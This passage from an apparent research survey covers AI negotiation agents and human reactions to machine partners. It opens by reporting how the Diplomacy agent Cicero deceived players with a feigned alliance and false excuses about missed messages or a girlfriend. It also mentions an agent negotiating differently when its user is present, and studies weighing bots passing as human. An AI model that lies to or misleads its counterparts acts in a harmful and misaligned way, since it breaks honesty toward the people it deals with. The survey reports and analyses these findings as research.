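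In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined Cicero's game records and called it "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs of its own. In their main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would help if anyone invaded it. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. In another game, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes, and it explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

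Zijlstra, who helped develop Cicero, describes a more regular pattern. When Cicero was about to attack or annoy a player, the value filter rejected its honest messages, so it stopped writing to them. If its plans still involved working with that player, it often opened the next turn by apologizing for not seeing their message in time and saying it would otherwise have changed its orders. The excuse was false, but it worked well as long as Cicero didn't repeat it with the same person.

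Cicero's design explains how it could be built for honesty and still mislead people. An intent consists only of moves, so Cicero could make up an excuse about a missed message or a girlfriend without contradicting its plan. The planner chose only the move for the current turn, and a model that imitates people supplied the moves for later turns. Cicero could therefore promise a lasting alliance, as a person might, without any plan to keep the promise.

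Park and colleagues go further and call the betrayal of England premeditated, because Cicero reassured England after agreeing with Germany on the attack. That description is doubtful, because Cicero's planner didn't consider how a message would affect a relationship in later turns. England was still misled, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it led others to accept, regardless of what its designers intended.

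Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure how often Cicero broke its word. Their software flagged a broken commitment in 0.8 percent of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5 percent of people's messages to each other, but only about half of the flagged cases were real. It also couldn't detect broken promises of alliance, which are much of what Park and colleagues object to. People suspected a lie in 14 percent of Cicero's messages and 7 percent of those from other people. These suspicions are poor evidence of actual lying, since the players knew they were playing with a program and spotted only 5 of the 45 lies that people told one another.

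The evidence suggests Cicero's messages were usually accurate about its next move and much less reliable about everything else. A designer who wants an honest agent would have to check whether each message matches the agent's current plan, and also what people will conclude from the agent's promises, excuses and silences.

### Human-anchored play in other games

More recent work on Diplomacy mostly studies general language models. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any of them play the full game without special training, and *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares their tactics with people's.

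Researchers have also penalized agents for departing from human play in Hanabi, a card game with limited hints. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses a range of *λ* values to imitate players of different skill, then trains an agent to play well with them. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses a similar penalty to build artificial partners that stand in for people in tests. These partners drifted far from human play during training when the penalty was small or absent, but stayed close when it was larger.

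Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* that copying people is not enough, because it doesn't identify the norms that make an encounter go well. They recorded 96 people in 3,456 rounds of a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Each player can speed up or slow down for a small penalty. The first to cross earns a bonus, and both receive a large penalty if they collide.

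The researchers then compared good rounds with bad ones. In good rounds, it became clear early who would go first, one player claimed priority while the other yielded, and the player with the better starting position or speed usually went ahead. The researchers wrote these principles into instructions for language models and used the results to train smaller models that could react in real time. When playing with people, a model trained this way scored nearly four times as much as the baseline strategy and 43 percent more than pairs of people.

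This approach addresses a weakness of an anchor learned from all human games, which copies people's failures along with their successes. In piKL, only the value estimates correct for the failures. But the crossing game has two players and two good outcomes, so a few principles can cover most of it. Writing such a list for Diplomacy would be much harder, because a good move depends on the board, six other players and everything they have said.

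## Language models as negotiators

A general language model can negotiate from a page of plain-language instructions. The designer doesn't have to assign points to every possible deal, write a menu of messages or record hundreds of practice games. The person can type anything and settle the terms in any order, which KBAgent had trouble handling.

A designer who uses a general language model to negotiate gives up a strategy that anyone can inspect. The fishing agent's builders could check the calculation behind its offers, and Cicero's planner chose a move before its language model wrote about it. A general model produces the offer and the wording together, so its designer learns how it bargains mainly by watching it.

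A language model may break even the simplest rule of bargaining, which is to refuse a deal worse than no deal. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on exercises from business school courses. ERNIE 4.5 broke this rule about 5 percent of the time. A program with a one-line check would never break it. GPT-4.1 got its calculations right only 5 percent of the time, while the newer GPT-5 got them right 99.6 percent of the time.

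### Trials against people

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is among the newest models tested against human negotiators. Zhu and colleagues had business students bargain with it at the end of a negotiation course. Each side had its own private scoring of deals and fallback, and they exchanged free-text messages for up to six rounds.

In one exercise, the students were selling a property and GPT-5 was the buyer. Over 68 sessions, GPT-5 got an average of 60.3 percent of the gap between the lowest price the seller would take and the highest the buyer would pay. If those limits were $500,000 and $600,000, for example, GPT-5 would pay about $540,000.

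In the other exercise, a recruiter and a job candidate settled several terms at once. The students had just been coached to trade one issue against another. They got 53.8 percent of the gains over 40 sessions, which was not significantly more than GPT-5 got.

Some of the 60 percent in the property sale may come from the buyer's role, because students always sold, GPT-5 always bought, and the researchers didn't run the same sale between two students. In the hiring exercise, where they assigned the roles at random, GPT-5 had no lead.

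*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 290 people talked to AI agents whose goals partly conflicted with theirs. Some people negotiated a salary and a start date with an AI hiring manager. In one version, moving the start from June 1 to August 1 lowered the candidate's score by 800 points and raised the manager's by 2,400, while an extra $5,000 of salary moved 1,500 points from the manager to the candidate. A candidate who accepted the later date in return for the raise gained 700 points, and the manager gained 900. Other people dealt with an agent that had a reason to hide something, such as a sales agent whose product didn't suit the customer.

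The researchers also ran 2,000 such conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides. In these simulations, the simulated person's personality mattered about as much as the traits they had given the AI agent. With real people, the agent's traits mattered much more, especially whether it sometimes showed its reasoning. Cohen and colleagues conclude that simulated users can't replace human ones in testing.

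That advice is sensible, but part of the difference may come from the participants. Half of the simulated people were designed to be disagreeable, while only 25 of the 290 real people were disagreeable, so the human study could hardly detect an effect of agreeableness.

### The chip-trading study

A good score also may not show how an agent earned it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and a custom Bayesian agent in the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other color, drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar.

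The players take turns proposing a trade, such as four green chips for three red ones, and the other two decide at the same time whether to accept. If both accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade. The game ends after nine proposals. The 216 human players kept what they gained, on top of a fixed payment.

The researchers measured each group against the best joint surplus, the largest total gain possible without leaving any player worse off than at the start. In the three-color version, people reached 59 percent of it and GPT-4o reached 62 percent. Across the three versions of the game, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 42 to 45 percent and the Bayesian agents reached 74 to 80 percent.

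The Bayesian agent starts with a probability for every combination of values the other players might have. Like the agent in the ultimatum example, it makes the offer that is worth most to it on average. But it assumes that a player accepts any trade that brings them a gain, however small, and refuses all others. After each reply, it discards the values that the reply rules out under this assumption.

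Suppose, to simplify, that there is one other player, who values a red chip at 20, 40 or 60 cents with equal probability. The agent values red chips at 80 cents and is willing to give four green chips, worth $2:

| Red chips requested | Agent's gain | Values at which the player accepts | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.40 | 20, 40 or 60 cents | $0.40 |
| 4 | $1.20 | 20 or 40 cents | $0.80 |
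| 9 | $5.20 | 20 cents | $1.73 |

The agent asks for nine chips, although it expects a refusal two times in three. If the player refuses, the agent rules out 20 cents and asks for four. Qian and colleagues found this pattern in the real games, where the Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they offered and were often refused.

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in very different ways. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o tended to offer more than it requested, sometimes five chips for one, and often proposed trades that would have cost it money. The other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted these offers.

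Such generosity doesn't change a group's total, because the price of a trade only moves money between players. Suppose ten blue chips are worth $2 to their owner and $9 to a buyer, so that selling them creates $7 of surplus, and green chips are worth 50 cents each to both. At a price of five green chips, the seller gains 50 cents and the buyer gains $6.50. At a price of ten, the seller gains $3 and the buyer gains $4. When all three players are copies of one model, another copy receives whatever one gives away.

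This matters because every group in the study consisted of a single kind of player. GPT-4o might have earned little among people who accepted its generous offers and made none in return. The Bayesian agents' partners accepted any profitable trade, which people in the ultimatum game don't always do. In the example, a player who values red chips at 20 cents gains only 20 cents from the nine-for-four trade. If they refuse because it seems unfair, the agent wrongly infers that they value red chips more highly and offers four for four, which gains them $1.20. People could therefore do well against this agent by refusing its offers, but the experiment didn't test this.

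Both language models were also versions from May 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Asking the models to draft several proposals and then choose one didn't improve the results much.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

Several of the same researchers then had 243 people play games with help from a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026, *Choose Your Agent*). In the earlier study, this model couldn't reliably propose valid trades, but with more elaborate instructions, groups of its copies outperformed groups of people.

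Each person played three games, one with each kind of help. An adviser suggested a move, a coach commented on a move the person had drafted, and a delegate moved for the person. On every turn, people could ignore the help and play by themselves.

People liked the adviser best (44 percent), and only 19 percent preferred the delegate. But only groups with access to delegates earned significantly more in total than groups without AI. The model's proposals created more joint surplus than people's own proposals in all three conditions, but people with an adviser or a coach changed or ignored many of the model's proposals and went back to the trades people usually make.

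The researchers call this a mismatch between preference and performance, but it is less clear that the players made a mistake. Each was paying attention to their own earnings, while the advantage of the model's proposals was in the total. The evidence that delegating helped the person who delegated was only suggestive, but players without help gained 21.6 percent more when others delegated, because they received better offers. Someone who rejects a suggestion that mostly benefits the other players may be protecting their own share.

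*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports that a user's presence changes how an agent negotiates. A designer who observes an agent with its user may therefore misjudge how it behaves alone.

### What the agent knows about its owner

Players in these experiments could see each chip's value on the screen, but few people have a similar list of values for the things they want. *Project Swap* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied agents that had to learn what their owners wanted. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about their taste. Agents running on Claude then traded the books on their behalf. A similar interview in *Project Deal*, an earlier Anthropic marketplace, had covered the items for sale, the asking prices and the style of bargaining.

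Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agent ranked the same ten from what it had learned in the chat. The two rankings agreed on 61 percent of pairs, or about 27 of 45, while guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for five minutes of conversation, but the agent still got many pairs wrong.

The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because the agents had too little information about their owners. A language model can therefore start work without a utility model, but it still needs the information that a utility model would contain. QOAgent received that information about its own side as a table of scores.

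Anthropic then ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's bargaining results more than the instructions did. If this holds outside the company, people who can't afford the best model won't be able to make up for a weaker one by writing better instructions.

### Improving a deal that people have made

A language model can also help both sides at once. Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested this in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* with 344 people, who bargained in pairs by text chat in January 2026. One person in each pair played a teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other played a business owner who wanted it.

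Some pairs kept the deal they reached. For the others, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and wrote a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted it, as they did 87 percent of the time. Pairs with the model were more satisfied with the final deal than pairs without it, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale, and thought it fairer.

People have a reason to be open once they have settled on a price. Before then, a buyer with an upcoming product launch hides the deadline because the seller could use it to demand more. Afterward, the buyer can mention it safely, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too. The revised deals rarely changed the price but added other terms, which people had almost never included on their own.

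Older software used formal utility models to improve deals that people had already reached, but it did much worse. Yang and Nyarko describe a study of *Inspire*, a negotiation website that computed improvements from preferences people had stated before the talks. Of 163 pairs whose deal could be improved for both sides, 52 entered the improvement stage and 21 ended up with a better deal. People's preferences can change during a negotiation, but *Inspire* didn't let users update theirs. Users also had to reopen the talks to get the improvement, whereas GPT-4.1 asked people about their current wishes and drafted the new deal for them.

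People in this experiment could copy their interests from their written instructions into the chat. Outside the laboratory, an interviewer would have to draw those interests out, which the agents in Project Swap did with only modest success. The experiment also had no group in which a human mediator, or just a reminder to think about other terms, replaced the model.

The procedure's rules offer some protection however badly the model performs, because each side can keep the deal it has. People can still misjudge a new term and accept a worse deal.

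### From observation to action

A language model may bargain badly because it misreads its partner, or because it reads the partner correctly but still chooses a poor reply. GPT-4 had the second problem in the battle of the sexes, where it predicted that its partner would alternate but didn't act on that prediction. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for both problems inside three open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss) in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*

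A language model turns its prompt into long lists of numbers before it produces a word. The researchers fitted simple formulas, called linear probes, that use these numbers to estimate something hidden from the model, such as an opponent's card in poker or how often an opponent plays each action. They call the estimate an internal belief, a term from game theory that doesn't imply the model believes things as a person does.

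In four of five tests, the probe's estimate was more accurate than the answer the model gave when asked. A designer who asks a model to assess its partner may therefore get a less accurate estimate than a probe would find inside the model. But the internal estimates gave too much weight to the first and latest rounds, and in long games they moved away from what Bayes' rule prescribes.

The other gap is between belief and action. The models often failed to choose the action that would give the highest payoff if their own estimate of the opponent was right. This was partly because they tended to favor one of the two letters used to label the actions. Adding the probe's estimate to the prompt made the models respond more strongly to that estimate, but their payoffs didn't consistently improve.

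Sobotka and colleagues calculated that the best reply to the decoded beliefs would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95 percent of games. The models were fairly small, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, and in the repeated games they were told to answer with only the letter of an action. The gap between beliefs and actions may be narrower in a larger model that reasons in writing first. The models' opponents were programs, and people would be harder to predict.

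### Adding a game solver

If a model is better at reading a situation than at choosing a reply, a designer can leave the choice to a formula. In 2024 Tian Xia and colleagues did this for a language model haggling over a price with another language model, which played the seller. A simple rule set each of the buyer's offers, and the buyer model wrote the message around it. The share of talks that ended in a deal rose from 27 to 89 percent, and the buyer's profits rose about tenfold.

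In the same year, Ian Gemp and colleagues went further and treated conversation as a game. The moves are tones for the next message, such as calm or assertive. An equilibrium solver chooses a tone, and the language model writes the message in it. In simulated talks about meeting times and fruit trades, and in debates, models that followed the solver got higher payoffs and were harder to exploit than models without it.

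Developers can also use a formal description of the payoffs to train a model. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a buyer on a payoff that a program can check. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, the trained model scored 0.41, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer scored 0.18. The trained model has only 30 billion parameters, so a clear measure of success can matter more than general ability.

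Adding structure but no solver helps less when the model is already strong. Zhu, Cui and their colleagues added one module that tracked what the other side seemed to want and another that set goals and tactics for each round. With these modules, several weaker models reached better joint deals when negotiating with copies of themselves. The modules made no significant difference to GPT-5's share against the students in the property sale.

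In all the solver tests, as in the chip-trading study, the partners were language models. This is a weakness because the rule that haggles best with a compliant program may be one that people resent. Chen and Huang (2026) instead had human retailers bargain with language models that played their suppliers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that the models reproduced many patterns of bargaining between people, but needed outside guidance about the lowest profit to accept before they behaved stably. Because that minimum is a single number, a program could check every offer against it before the person sees the offer.

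## How people treat a partner they believe is a machine

In the city game, the S# study and Cicero's league games, agents did well with people who didn't know which partner was a program. An agent that works with the public may have to disclose what it is, and people may then treat it differently. A response model fitted to play between people could predict that play perfectly and still be wrong about how people will treat the agent.

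Knowing that a partner is a machine could change how much a person cares about the partner's payoff, or what they expect the partner to do. Someone might offer a machine less because they don't mind being unfair to it, or because they expect it to accept anything.

### The same players under two labels

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured the effect of the AI label alone. Their 2,234 participants, recruited in the United States, bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could make a deal and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. Each point was worth about 26 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes.

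Every player was a person, but the screen labeled each opponent as either human or AI. Players couldn't see their own label. The table covers the groups that contained both labels. Its last row shows what players labeled human offered when they faced one opponent with each label.

| Average | Labeled human | Labeled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per round | 87.9p | 72.5p |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
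| Earnings in those rounds | 99.6p | 87.3p |
| Points received in a first offer | 3.33 | 2.39 |

Players labeled AI earned about 18 percent less. The researchers attributed 71 percent of the gap to worse terms and 29 percent to exclusion. Even when all three players accepted a deal, those labeled AI got less. Players labeled AI also offered less to others with that label, and the gap did not clearly change over the ten rounds.

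The researchers told some groups that the AI acted independently and others that it might be deciding on behalf of a person. The gap was 16.0 pence with the first description and 14.8 pence with the second. A statistical test could not quite rule out a difference of about 7 pence, the smallest the researchers had considered important, so the description could matter somewhat.

With a real agent, low earnings could mean that it bargains badly. Here the researchers assigned the labels without regard to how anyone played, and players didn't know their own labels, so the two groups should have bargained equally well on average. The gap in earnings therefore comes from how others treated them. One weakness is that nearly a third of the people who joined a group dropped out or were excluded, and the researchers don't report whether this varied by label.

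The study's design doesn't show why people offered less. They may have expected an AI to settle for less, or felt less need to be fair to it. The low offers didn't clearly earn people more points. They kept 5.37 points in two-player deals with an AI partner and 5.26 with a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. People might also react differently to a real AI agent, because the supposed AIs in this study bargained like people.

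### Expecting a machine to reason better

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a game in groups of three, trying to guess two thirds of the group's average number for a prize of £3. In equilibrium, every player chooses 0. Each student chose a number against two other students, and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

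In such a small group, a player's own number noticeably affects the average. A student who expects both opponents to choose 50 should choose about 29, which makes the average 43 and the target 28.7. A student who expects the opponents to reason further should choose a lower number.

The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. The share who chose 0 rose from 4.2 to 15.3 percent. Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said that the models could work out the answer. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize, and one expected the models to cooperate with each other. The four students' reason is odd, because the players would share the prize if they all chose the same number, whatever it was.

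Both 2023 models chose 50. Any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50, so the students who chose 0 won even though they had badly misjudged the models. Misjudging a partner could hurt a player in a stag hunt, where a player who wrongly expects cooperation gets nothing.

The evidence for a difference in the averages is fairly weak. All the students played against people first, so they may have chosen lower numbers later because they had thought about the game for longer. In three of the four sessions, they had played several versions of the game before making the choice that the researchers compared. The averages in those sessions differed by only 4.1, which was not statistically significant. The share of students who chose 0 still rose from 5.6 to 16.7 percent, a borderline result.

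### Standards for an agent that acts for someone

People may also hold machines to different standards. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied this with the dictator game, in which one player divides £10 and the other has no say. They asked 1,153 people in Britain to rate how socially appropriate each division was. Participants could earn a bonus for matching the most common answer, so the ratings reflect what people think others approve of. Depending on the version, either the player or a language model acting on the player's behalf chose the division.

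People rated an equal split highest in both versions. But they rated 8 of the 11 possible divisions as less appropriate when the model chose them, including the equal split, whose rating fell by about 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated refusals in the ultimatum game. They considered it more acceptable to refuse a model's offer than a person's, but only when the offer was more than half the total. Their ratings didn't clearly differ for low offers. They also objected no more to a model refusing an offer on its owner's behalf than to a person refusing it. A very generous offer may therefore earn an agent less goodwill than it would earn a person, although people might not act on the opinions they gave.

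### Honesty and efficiency

An agent could avoid these reactions by passing as a person. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues examined what it would gain. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or S++, the version of S# without messages. They told about half the truth about their partner and gave the rest false information.

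People cooperated in 46 percent of rounds with the bot S++ and 41 percent with other people. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less if they believed their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. S++ did better than a human partner when people thought it was human, but worse when they knew it was a bot. The effect of believing a partner was a bot wasn't significant in the first round, but it appeared in the second and persisted.

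In another version, the researchers told 190 people that they would probably do better if they treated the bot like a human. This made essentially no difference. The reaction also affected the algorithm, whose aspiration (its estimate of the achievable payoff) fell further when people knew they were playing a bot.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues conclude that society may have to choose between machines that disclose what they are and machines that are more efficient. People might agree to a general policy that lets machines hide what they are, but asking for consent in each interaction would reveal the machine. The researchers compare hiding a machine's identity to auditioning orchestra musicians behind a screen. The comparison is imperfect because the jury knows about the screen, while people who mistake a bot for a person have a false belief.

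A later experiment suggests a possible compromise, which is to tell people only that their partner might be using AI. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for a participant, who kept the winnings. People were less fair, trusting and cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT had made their partner's decision. When they knew only that their partner might have used it, they behaved much as they did with a person.

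A general notice that some partners use AI might avoid both deceiving people and most of the harm. But participants in this experiment handed about 40 percent of their decisions to AI. If people come to assume that nearly every partner is a machine, the notice may have the same effect as a label.

### When the label matters less

Some studies find that believing a partner is a machine has little or no effect on how people treat it. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) had 236 people play ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. Each player received 100 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a shared pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among all four.

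People contributed about as much when the bot was labeled an AI on screen as when it was labeled a human. The difference was 0.4 tokens, and a test ruled out an effect of more than 5 tokens.

The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the bot had done. The other is that most of the group was human. The first seems more convincing. The effect on the other players did not differ significantly between a bot that always contributed everything and one that never contributed, so very little information about the bot reached them. Players also couldn't punish the bot without punishing two people, since everyone got the same share of the pot. In the group-bargaining study, a human majority didn't protect players labeled AI. The gap was 22 pence with a human majority and 12 with an AI majority.

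How people treat a machine partner also depends on the kind of decision. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people in Osaka bargain over 100 points with either each other or GPT-5.4. The players made up to three alternating offers, and delay reduced the payoffs. The table compares some of their results with those of Dvorak and colleagues.

| Study | Decision | With a person | With an AI |
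|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 |
| Fu and colleagues | Opening offers below half that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Dvorak and colleagues | Average offer in the ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Dvorak and colleagues | Lowest offer people would accept | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Dvorak and colleagues | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |

In these studies, people offered an AI less than they offered a human, but were about as willing to accept its offers. Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues report in *Ultimatum Bargaining* that people generally didn't distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents.

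These effects are also small compared with the errors of equilibrium predictions. In the Osaka game, the equilibrium opening offer for a player who cares only about points is 16, but people offered the AI more than twice that. A model fitted to games between people would have been off by 3.5 points, while the equilibrium prediction was off by 22.

It is less clear whether people treat an AI better when a person benefits from its earnings. The penalty persisted in the group-bargaining study when participants were told the AI represented someone, and in the games where ChatGPT decided for a participant. But Ozkes and colleagues found that people gave up more when an algorithm's earnings went to a person. In a third version of the Osaka game, the AI's points could go to another participant, and people accepted 97.6 percent of its low offers but didn't offer it significantly more. The researchers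 had told them only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, so some may have accepted for their own benefit.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) combined 146 studies in which human and artificial partners performed equally well. People were less helpful and generous toward the artificial partners, but trust and task performance were generally similar. Believing that a partner is a machine may therefore matter less in a shared task than when people divide money. The review's literature search ended in February 2024, so it offers little evidence on how people react to recent language models.

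### Adding the label to a response model

The simplest correction adds one term to the S-shaped formula that many response models use:

*p*(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*s* + *c* × *L*)))

Here *s* is the score from a model of play between people, *L* is 1 if the person believes the partner is an AI and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the effect of the label. The fall from 56 to 49 percent in the prisoner's dilemma corresponds to a *c* of about −0.28. If the original model gives someone an 80 percent chance of cooperating with a person, the corrected model gives them a 75 percent chance of cooperating with a partner they believe is an AI.

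Each kind of decision needs its own *c*. For accepting low offers in Osaka, *c* would be close to zero. The label can still change which offer an agent should make, because it affects what the agent can expect after a refusal. In the earlier bargaining example, the agent expected 3 units after a refusal, and offering 3 was slightly better than offering 4 (5.60 against 5.55). If the label lowers that expectation by 18 percent, to 2.46 units, offering 3 is worth 4.55 + 0.35 × 2.46 = 5.41 and offering 4 is worth 5.10 + 0.15 × 2.46 = 5.47. The agent should then offer 4, even though people are as likely to accept each offer as before.

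In the experiment with ChatGPT, people who weren't sure what their partner was behaved as they did with a person. This suggests that averaging the predictions for a person and an AI would be wrong for these cases. The model needs a separate value of *c* for an unknown partner.

An average can also hide opposite reactions. Half of the students in the guessing game chose lower numbers against the language models than against people, but 38 percent chose higher ones. In level-k terms, some students seem to have expected the models to use more steps of reasoning than people do, and others fewer. An agent could treat these groups as player types and update the probability that a person belongs to each as it observes their play.
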